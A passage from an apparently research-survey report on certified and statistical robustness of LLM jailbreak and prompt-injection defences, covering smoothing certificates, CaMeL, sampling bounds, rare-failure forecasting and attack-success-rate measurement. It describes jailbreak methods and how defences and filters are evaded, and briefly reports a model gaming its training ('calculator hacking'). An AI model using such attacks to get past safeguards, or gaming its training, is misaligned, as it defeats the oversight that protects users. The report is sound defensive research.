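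The arithmetic is a proof, but the 5% comes from an experiment with one attack on one model. The fitted curve also levels off at 1.3%, so no choice of *k* would support an ε of 1%. A more serious problem is that the curve averages over many attack strings, while each vote concerns a single string. If every string survives 5% of the alterations, voting removes nearly all the risk. But a 5% average is also consistent with one string in twenty surviving every alteration, and voting does nothing against those strings. An attacker would look for them and reuse them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random changes, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. Their guarantee is partly an empirical certification in the sense used here, because it depends on the attacks, sample and model used in a test.

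### What Chen and colleagues certify

Chen and colleagues drop assumptions about the attack and return to the masking argument. To determine whether its bound can be improved, they consider every detector with the observed score *p* on the original prompt and find the one that does worst on the attacked prompt.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag to a given weight with the best total value. Each possible altered copy is an item whose weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it and whose value is the probability that the attacked prompt does. The worst detector flags copies with a total weight of *p* and the smallest possible total value. One can find it by sorting the copies by the ratio of value to weight and taking those with the lowest ratio first.

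With masking, a copy that still shows any of the original tokens the attack replaced could not have come from the attacked prompt, so its value is zero. These copies have a total weight of 1 − *b*ᵈ. The worst detector flags all of them first, which leaves *p* − (1 − *b*ᵈ) for copies that both prompts can produce. This is the earlier bound, so improving it requires knowing more about the detector than its score. The same method gives a bound for defences that replace tokens with random ones instead of masking them. For an equal score and the usual rates of replacement, that bound is never worse than the masking bound, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens it is rarely much better.

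Chen and colleagues certified detectors that ask a language model whether a request is harmful. They made a million altered copies of each of 50 AdvBench requests, and a second model tried to repair every copy before the detector read it. When they randomly replaced 10% of tokens, the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. Detectors based on three smaller open models averaged between 1.02 and 1.86.

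These radii depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector classifies a prompt as harmful if its score is at least 0.000046, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. Chen and colleagues chose this value after drawing 100,000 copies of each prompt in a harmless set and seeing no false alarms, but they did not check it on a separate set. With a threshold of 0.1, the average radius is zero. Even with the low threshold, a detector that flagged all of a million masked copies would have a radius of at most 4 at this masking rate.

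The low threshold also means the certified detector needs a lot of computation to run. If an attacked prompt scored exactly at the threshold, 1,000 copies would include a flagged one only about 4.5% of the time, and a system would need about 100,000 copies to get one 99% of the time. The certificate describes the exact average over all copies, which a deployed filter could only approximate, and only with a great deal of computation. Certifying the full set of configurations took about two weeks on eight H800 data-centre processors.

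For short requests, a radius of two tokens is close to the largest that makes sense. Chen and colleagues marked the critical tokens in each request by hand and estimated that an average of 2.12 tokens could change before the request might stop being harmful. One of their configurations, which used GPT-4o to repair masked copies, reached a radius of 2.76. GPT-4o had apparently begun to reconstruct harmful requests from prompts that no longer contained them, so part of that radius may cover prompts that the detector should have let through.

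Certificates have more room for improvement on longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the hand-marked estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certified radius was only 6.84. Random changes hit critical words as often as filler, and Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing would have to treat tokens according to their importance.

The paper also reports an average radius of 6.41 tokens for a detector based on Llama 3 (8B) in its "suffix setting", where the first ten tokens of the request stay fixed and the attacker may replace only tokens after them. The defence adds 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, then randomly replaces a quarter of everything after the first ten tokens. The radius is larger partly because the attacker cannot change the opening of the request, and it does not mean that an attacker may append any six tokens. If the defence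 replaces everything after the first ten tokens at random, the certified radius becomes infinite, because nothing the attacker changes reaches the detector. Any harmless context in that region is lost too.

### The gap between the proofs and the attacks

The same researchers attacked several defences with full knowledge of how they worked, adding 20 tokens to each request (see the section on adapted attacks for the method). With four defences that use no randomness, including a perplexity filter and a safety reminder, the model refused at most 2% of requests. With each of three randomised defences, SmoothLLM, random masking and random token replacement, it refused between 62% and 88%.

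The certificates guarantee nothing against a 20-token attack. Even with a million flagged copies, masking a quarter of the tokens cannot certify robustness to more than seven attack tokens. The certificates concern a detector's verdict on the prompt, whereas the attack experiment looked for refusal phrases in a complete system's replies. The certified 0% and the measured 80% to 88% are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the masking defence's true robustness. Chen and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable.

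They believe that the attack-based figures are much too high, because random changes hinder the search for attacks, much as spoiled gradients hindered it for image classifiers. As evidence, they note that adding a short sentence telling the model not to answer makes their masking-based detector call a harmful request safe. This shows that the detector is not robust to 20 added tokens, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because a model that obeyed the sentence would refuse. How far true robustness lies below 62% to 88% remains unknown.

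The certificates for detectors also do not cover paraphrases that change more tokens than the radius allows, or insertions and deletions, which shift every later token and so count as many replacements. They do not show that a flagged prompt was harmful, that the detector catches harmful requests outside the test set, or that the model behind the detector gives a safe reply.

### Certificates from 2026

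Hiding most of a prompt makes the rest hard for a model to interpret. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, address this by training the model on prompts with missing tokens. Their defence keeps the system prompt intact, randomly picks *k* of the user's *n* tokens and blocks the model's attention to the others. It then takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. They report that this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters.

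The training is a sensible response to low scores, but the certificate has an error. Let *H* be the probability that a random selection of *k* tokens contains none of those the attacker replaced. The paper certifies the vote if the winner's lead is greater than 1 − 2*H*. But in the worst case, the attacker can flip every copy that contains a replaced token, which moves 1 − *H* of the vote from the winner to the loser, so the lead must be greater than 2 − 2*H*.

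Suppose, for example, that a prompt has four user tokens and each copy keeps two, which gives six possible copies. The model refuses on the three copies that include the first token and on one other, so refusal wins by four to two. The first token is absent from half the copies, so *H* is 0.5 and the printed condition requires only a lead greater than zero. It therefore certifies the vote against one replaced token. But an attacker who replaces the first token could flip three refusals, and compliance would win by five to one. This error does not affect the measured fall in attack success, but any radius calculated from the printed condition needs recalculating.

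Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, extend SmoothLLM with a repair step. Their defence damages each copy by changing characters or words, then restores it to normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. The model answers the repaired copies and a majority vote decides. They prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

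α ≥ 1/2 + √(log(1/ε) / (2*N*)).

For ten copies and 95% success, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70, so the bound is loose, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. The more important limitation is that the theorem assumes a high refusal rate on single copies, which an attacker would try to prevent. To relate α to the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume that it rises by at least a fixed amount for each extra unit. They call this minimum rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, so it cannot guarantee that α rises at all. The theorem explains why voting helps once most copies are safe, but it does not certify any prompt against an unknown attack.

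*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) analyses the last layer of a filter instead of testing altered prompts. A typical filter converts the whole prompt to a list of numbers *h*, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues collected these lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them, giving each number a minimum and a maximum. The lowest score in a box is found by taking the minimum of every number with a positive weight and the maximum of every number with a negative weight. If this lowest score is above the filter's threshold, the filter flags everything in the box.

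For trained filters based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 (8B), every box tested contained a point that the filter would miss. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds, so any box enclosing one of them had to fail. The result confirms that the filters make mistakes, which ordinary testing had also found, but it does not show how many other texts in the boxes they would miss. Many points in a box may not correspond to any text.

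Kezins and colleagues also fitted smooth probability distributions to the same lists and calculated how much of each distribution the filter would flag. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, they calculated 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 toxic test texts, the filters caught 85, 100 and 86 respectively. GPT-2 caught fewer than calculated, so the calculated figures are not reliable lower bounds even for ordinary toxic text. They depend on how well the fitted distribution matches the data. BERT reached 100% with a lower threshold, but then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

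These percentages measure average risk under a fitted distribution, and an attacker has no reason to draw prompts from it. The proof also begins after the network has turned the prompt into numbers. The proof would be more useful if it also established which numbers an attacker's prompts can produce, but that brings back the problem of analysing the whole network.

### Rewritten requests

All certificates for altered prompts assume that the attacked prompt stays close to some original or that the attack breaks easily. Attacks that rewrite a request in fluent language meet neither assumption, and the available tests suggest that the defences are much weaker against them. PAIR is an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success by a factor of 50 to 100, but it only halved PAIR's success against Vicuna and GPT-4,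 though it reduced it by a factor of 29 against GPT-3.5. Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise found that PAIR's prompts survive more changed characters than GCG's.

Random changes to a prompt can even make a model refuse fewer attacks. Chen and colleagues tried an attack that puts examples of compliance before the request. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement. This is consistent with the certificates, because the added examples are far outside any certified radius. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are less effective against long, natural-looking prompts written by people.

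### Guarantees placed outside the model

For prompt injection, designers can avoid most of these difficulties by limiting what the model's output can do. A monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly if it sees every action in time to block it (see the previous section). *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, an assistant built around this idea.

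Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to the colleague named in some meeting notes. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the colleague's address, fetch the report and send it. A second model reads the notes and returns the address but cannot call tools. Instructions hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

They could still make the second model return the attacker's address. To guard against this, ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before the report goes out, the software checks the action against a written policy, for example that only people with access to a document may receive it. If the check fails, the software blocks the action or asks the user.

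This guarantee holds even if neither model resists manipulation. It covers every wording of an injection because the software's checks do not depend on the wording. It requires a correct policy, correct software, and users who read the warnings before giving approval. It covers only actions and the flow of data, so hidden text can still make the second model return a false summary.

The design also makes the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for assistants that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It has particular trouble when the right steps depend on what the assistant reads, for example when a user says "do whatever this email asks". The first model cannot plan those steps without seeing the email, and if the email's contents determined them, its author would control what the assistant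 does, which the design is meant to prevent.

Proof-carrying pipelines apply a similar principle to individual actions or programs. They borrow from proof-carrying code, a technique George Necula developed in the 1990s, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules. A small checker can verify the proof before the program runs, so the recipient does not have to trust the supplier. In an AI system, the model can propose both the action and the proof, and the checker rejects any action whose proof fails. A manipulated model may still stop the system from doing useful work, but it cannot get a forbidden action past a correct checker.

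Someone still has to write the rules in a form that a program can check. "Never send a file to an address outside the company" is easy to formalise if the system has a reliable list of addresses, while "never send anything embarrassing" has no such form. The checker will also reject a permitted action when the model fails to find a proof, so strict rules can block legitimate work even when nobody is attacking.

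## Statistical bounds from random sampling

A tester who cannot prove that a system never fails may still be able to bound how often it fails. The tester chooses a probability distribution over inputs, draws a random sample from it, has a judge mark each response and calculates a range for the true failure rate. This requires only query access, so it works on closed commercial models of any size. Several research groups call the result a certificate. In this report it counts as an empirical certification, because it bounds an average over one distribution, while a certificate with a radius covers every input in its set.

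### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the tester draws *n* inputs independently and the judge counts *k* failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, turns these two numbers into a lower and an upper bound on the true failure rate. The upper bound *p*ᵤ is the rate at which a result as good as this one, with *k* failures or fewer, would have a probability of only α/2:

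Σ (*n* choose *j*) *p*ᵤʲ (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α/2, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*.

The lower bound is the failure rate at which *k* or more failures would have probability α/2. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, whatever that rate is.

The formula becomes very simple when there are no failures. A tester who wants only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ = 0.05 and therefore

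*p*ᵤ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* random samples produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 samples, the bound is about 0.1%. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two tails and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/*n*.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, another 1,000 independent draws would produce at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the true rate equals the 95% upper bound from *n* clean samples, the chance that *m* further draws all succeed is 0.05^(*m*/*n*). To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many clean samples as there will be draws after release. A service that handles a million requests a day would need about 58 million clean samples to cover its first day.

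The same 0.1% failure rate could also come from very different systems. One might fail every time on one prompt in a thousand, while another might fail on every prompt once in a thousand replies. Someone who picks one prompt at random and submits it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of causing at least one failure in the first system and a 63% chance in the second. The bound is the same for both because it averages over prompts and replies.

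The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the tester fixed the sample size in advance. A tester who keeps sampling and stops when the result looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence. The bound also covers only the failures that the judge detects, so if the judge misses half the harmful replies, the measured failure rate will be about half the true rate.

### Choosing the distribution

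The distribution, the judge and the property to be measured together form a specification. In an early example, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in the gender or race they mentioned, and used a detector to check whether the replies treated the two groups differently. They put the same random prefix before both prompts. Some prefixes were random tokens, and others combined instructions from several known jailbreaks, with a few tokens changed. For open models, they also added noise to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model. They drew 50 prefixes for each pair and calculated a 95% interval for the probability of unbiased replies.

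On 250 pairs about gender and professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased replies 99.8% of the time without a prefix and 99.9% with the original main jailbreak. With the mixed jailbreaks, the bounds on its rate of unbiased replies averaged 80% to 96%. Random variations on a known jailbreak therefore exposed failures that the original had not exposed.

With 50 samples, the lower bound is only 93% even if every reply is unbiased, so the test could not distinguish between the best models. The detector also agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases. The intervals account for sampling error but not for the detector's errors, which could easily be larger.

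Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, applied the method to whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime from HarmBench, a public test set, and collected 100 related but less harmful questions for each. They defined four ways to draw a sequence of questions. The first picks questions at random and sometimes puts a jailbreak in front. The second and third form chains of questions with similar meanings, and one of these two methods requires the chain to end close to the harmful goal. In the fourth, a simulated attacker tends to ask questions closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal. GPT-4o judged whether any reply achieved the goal.

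The table gives the median lower and upper bounds on the failure rate across the 40 cybercrime goals, excluding chains with a free ending. The bounds are based on 50 sampled conversations for each goal and distribution.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Chain ending near the goal | Reacting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
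| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |

The last column shows that random sampling can cover an attacker who adapts. Each question depends on the previous reply, but every conversation starts afresh, so the conversations are independent. The bound applies only to this strategy, which the tester must fix in advance.

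Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest bounds in every column, but other comparisons depend on the choice of distribution. On the chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large both had bounds of 55.4% to 82.1% with random questions and jailbreaks, so a tester who used only this distribution would have called them equally safe. With chains ending near the goal, the bounds were 22.9% to 50.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 43.2% to 71.8% for Mistral Large.

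Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of their certificates with a hypothetical interval of 40% to 60%, which they take to mean that at least 40% of all possible question sequences can succeed. This follows only if every sequence is equally likely. Otherwise, the successful sequences have at least 40% of the total probability, and a few common ones might account for most of that.

### A lower bound without waiting for a failure

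When failures are rare, a random sample usually contains none, and the lower bound on the failure rate is then zero regardless of the sample's size. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) obtain a better lower bound by searching for harmful replies rather than relying on them to appear by chance.

When the prompt is fixed, the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The possible replies form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Searching this tree for harmful replies gives a lower bound on the probability of failure. The bound assumes that once a reply has become harmful, nothing added later makes it harmless, so the whole probability of that branch counts as failure. For example, if the search finds a harmful opening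 of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, the prompt must fail at least 0.1% of the time. Finding a separate harmful branch with a probability of 0.04% would raise the lower bound to 0.14%.

To find such branches, Nazeri and colleagues calculate the direction in which the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless replies. The search favours branches whose activations point in this direction and that are reasonably probable. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid. The bound needs no confidence level because the search adds up exact probabilities.

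One experiment tested Llama 3.2 (3B) with a request for the best ways to rob a bank, allowing ordinary sampling and a search method 1,000 tokens of output each. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave an interval of 0 to 10% for the failure rate. At the same temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, the search proved a failure rate of at least 1.3 in a million. For Phi-4 and a different request, the best lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion, which is too small to matter in practice.

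Like a successful attack, this kind of bound can show that a prompt is not perfectly safe, but it cannot show that a prompt is safe. It also gives the exact probability of the harmful replies found. The true rate for the bank robbery prompt could be anywhere from 1.3 in a million to 10%, a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The method also requires access to activations and token probabilities, which providers of closed models rarely give. In several of the experiments, the judge only checked for words on a short list.

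### Choosing a filter with a guarantee

The studies so far measure a finished system, but developers can also use the same statistics to choose a defence. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, study filters made from a general-purpose language model and a system prompt that tells it to answer "block" or "allow". They look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs while keeping the missed-attack rate *R* below a chosen limit *r*. Their guarantee is

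Pr(*R* ≤ *r*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random choice of test data and δ is 0.10 in the experiments. If no prompt passes, the method returns none.

Testing many prompts makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 bad prompts, each with a 10% chance of passing, at least one will probably pass. The simpler of the two methods writes 20 prompts first and then divides the permitted error among them, so that each must pass at 99.5% confidence. When data are scarce, a prompt then needs a miss rate well below the limit to be certified. With the 149 test attacks in the smallest prompt-injection set, a prompt can miss at most 5, or 3.4%, and still earn a certificate for a 10% limit. With 903 attacks, it can miss about 67, or 7.4%.

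The second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier results. Rewriting them without restriction would fit them to the test data and invalidate the statistics, so the method reveals only limited information about each result and counts it against a fixed limit. It found a certified prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while the simpler method failed to find one in 4 of them.

Tighter limits on missed attacks made the filters block more harmless documents. With GPT-4o mini as the filter and a 10% limit, the second method's prompt missed 2% of new attacks in BIPIA, a set of documents with hidden injections, but let through only 58% of harmless documents. With a 30% limit, it missed 20% and let through 86%. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the experiment on 50 random divisions of the data with a 20% limit. The method certified a prompt in 49, and all 49 stayed within the limit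 on new test attacks. The result supports the statistics, but every division came from the same collection, so the experiment does not test whether that collection resembles the attacks a real service would face.

Jawad and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. A new mix of attacks, a different group of users or a change to the underlying model can invalidate it. The guarantee does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter or try repeatedly. In a separate test, the researchers let an attacker submit up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 injections. The prompt with the 10% limit missed at most two of the 30 (7%), while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed 80% within 40 attempts. The difference is large, but two misses in 30 are consistent with a true miss rate of almost 20%. The attacker also used a prepared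 list of alterations that was not tailored to the filter.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Under the rule of three, demonstrating a very low failure rate directly requires an impractically large sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore try to extrapolate from small samples. Even when a model refuses every request in a test, some requests come closer to succeeding than others. Jones and colleagues measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

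Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under the assumptions of Jones and colleagues, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 exceeds 0.034% and one in 1,000 exceeds 1.8%. The values of −ln *Q* are then 8 and 4, so each tenfold increase in *n* halves −ln *Q*. The forecast is 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 14% and 37%. A failure that seemed unlikely in the test would be common for the worst query after release. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

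They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data. A developer can use forecasts this rough as a warning that trouble is likely, but not as a guaranteed bound.

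Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes only a single pass through the model. In a smaller test that sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. All the tests assumed that later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. None extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, whereas a large service may receive billions of queries.

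*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful replies. The method samples replies from a less safe copy of the model, made by altering its activations, and weights each harmful reply by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. If the copy gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as 0.001 of a failure. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

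If *F*(*t*) is the share of queries whose risk is at most *t*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *t* is 1 − *F*(*t*)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts by estimating *F* from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests and predicting the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so this test is much easier than extrapolating a hundredfold. The set contained 25 versions of each request, and a random split would put versions of the same request in both groups.

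Safety training does not necessarily make such forecasts more reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which uses the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, points out that if training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail does not change. The forecast may therefore still underestimate the worst case.

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose 10% of prompts make a model write more than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those lead to more than 2,000, and 10% of those to more than 4,000. The last event has a probability of 0.1%, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 10%, because each stage generates new prompts similar to those that produced the longest replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure excessively long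 and repetitive replies with as few as 200 queries. The method needs a score that shows how close each reply came to failing. Length works as a score for long replies, but a flat refusal gives little sign of how close the model was to complying.

The most realistic test of forecasts is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. It then used the share of bad replies to predict their rate after release. For three GPT-5-series releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates.

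The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, not to changes in what users asked. In their planned statistical test, the simulation showed no overall improvement over assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, which developers most need to predict.

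### Attackers choose their prompts

An attacker can ignore the tester's distribution and search for inputs that fail. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that their specifications describe average behaviour, not the worst case. Their random prefixes can be any string of the chosen length, so the distribution includes every jailbreak of that length, but a sample of 50 will almost never contain one. On the gender prompts, Mistral 7B's average bounds on the probability of an unbiased reply were 92% to 100% with random prefixes and 22% to 42% with mixed jailbreaks.

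If the attacker is at most *M* times as likely as the tester to choose any given prompt, the attacker's success rate is at most *M* times the true failure rate under the tester's distribution. If testing gives an upper bound of 0.1% on that failure rate, the bound on the attacker's success rate reaches 100% when *M* is 1,000, and the guarantee is then useless. An attacker who always sends one prompt that the tester would draw once in a billion samples has an *M* of a billion.

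Even ordinary rewording can change the risk of a harmful reply by a large factor. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to get around any defence. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest of 25 versions raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%.

Wang and colleagues reply that a large enough space of conversations contains a harmful one for every language model, so models can be compared by how often they fail but not by whether they can fail. This is a good reason to measure failure rates, provided that the models are tested on the same distribution and scored by the same judge. But a failure rate doesn't measure how hard failures are to find. Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts with no obvious pattern, and another fails on only 0.01%, all containing a phrase that circulates online. The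 second is easier to attack deliberately, even though its failure rate is 100 times lower.

A high lower bound on the failure rate indicates a risk from any attacker, because anyone can copy the tester's procedure. Someone who draws conversations as Wang and colleagues did, with random questions and jailbreaks, can expect DeepSeek-R1 to fail in most of them on a typical cybercrime goal. A low upper bound is reassuring only about people whose prompts resemble the tester's sample, such as ordinary users who might trigger a failure by accident, or casual attackers who paste in jailbreaks from the tester's collection.

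## Fixed test sets and the meaning of attack success rate

Most published robustness figures come from a fixed test set, or benchmark, which is a list of harmful requests that many testers share. Even on the same test set, attack success rates are often not comparable, because testers differ in how many attempts they allow, which settings they use and what they count as harmful.

### How a fixed test works

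The benchmark's designers write the base requests and sort them into categories such as cybercrime or weapons. The tester then turns each request into an attack. Some benchmarks supply stored attacks, which are finished prompts or templates that worked on earlier models. Others supply standard attack programs, such as GCG or PAIR, which generate new prompts for each target model. The target model replies, a judge marks the replies, and the tester reports the attack success rate (ASR). To measure a defence, the tester runs the same attacks with and without it.

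A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, so a useful test also includes harmless requests. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals of dangerous biological requests, cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Another benchmark, FORTRESS, pairs adversarial prompts with harmless counterparts and scores models on both.

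HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, remain common reference points. HarmBench has 400 requests in seven categories and fixes details such as how many tokens each model may generate. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories and distinguishes attackers by their access to the model. Recent models now usually refuse the requests when they are sent unmodified. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) sent unmodified requests to ten models and found an average attack success rate of 10.55% on HarmBench and 3.86% on the older AdvBench.

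Developers' own test sets also become too easy to be useful. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it would replace its standard set of disallowed requests with a harder one, because its recent models passed the old set almost perfectly and the results were no longer informative. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. Anthropic (2026) likewise added harder tests of its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6.

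The replacements take several forms. Some, like *BioTIER*, cover one field in depth. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes building a fixed set from the output of attack programs, which testers can renew when it is no longer useful. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak instead of by a percentage (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The industry consortium MLCommons has a benchmark with its own reporting rules, which a later section covers.

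### What a success rate estimates

In a drug trial, the survival rate among the participants matters mainly as an estimate of survival among future patients. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an ASR is an estimate in the same sense. The underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, depends on three choices:

- the success criteria *s*, which determine whether a reply *R* to a request *P* counts as harmful
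- the distribution *D* of requests that the tester wants to draw conclusions about
- the conditions *C*, which include the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the model's settings.

For a single attempt, the estimand is

α = Pr(*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1),

where *P* comes from *D* and the model produces *R* under the conditions *C*. A tester rarely has *s* or *D* and has to use substitutes, namely a judge and a list of requests.

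Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately. Two-year survival on a new drug can't be fairly compared with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak research often makes unfair comparisons like this, and that papers often don't define ASR clearly.

Attack success rates are often confusing because testers combine attempts in different ways. Suppose a tester tries two attack templates on 100 requests. The first works on 40 requests, the second works on 30, and both work on 10. The templates succeed on 35% of requests on average, the better one succeeds on 40%, and at least one succeeds on 60%. Papers can report any of these figures as "attack success rate", and published papers have used the label "Top-1" for both the 40% and the 60% figures. If the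 tester chose the better template using the same 100 requests, it will probably do slightly worse than 40% on new ones.

Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar problem. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the benchmark's designers wrote milder requests about adult content. The comparison would be sound if both sets of requests came from real traffic, but it would then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in use, not how easily an attacker could cause it.

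### One attempt or 392

The main case study concerns Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its tokens. Huang and colleagues, who invented it, reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 (13B), compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

For each request, they drew 8 replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge marked that one. GCG ran for 500 steps to improve its attack string, but the model gave only one reply to the final version. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single reply does.

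If each reply to a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. An attack that almost always fails on a given request can thus score close to 100% if the tester allows enough attempts:

| Chance per reply | 10 replies | 50 replies | 392 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
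| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

None of this shows that GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would use 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search and count a request as broken if any of them worked.

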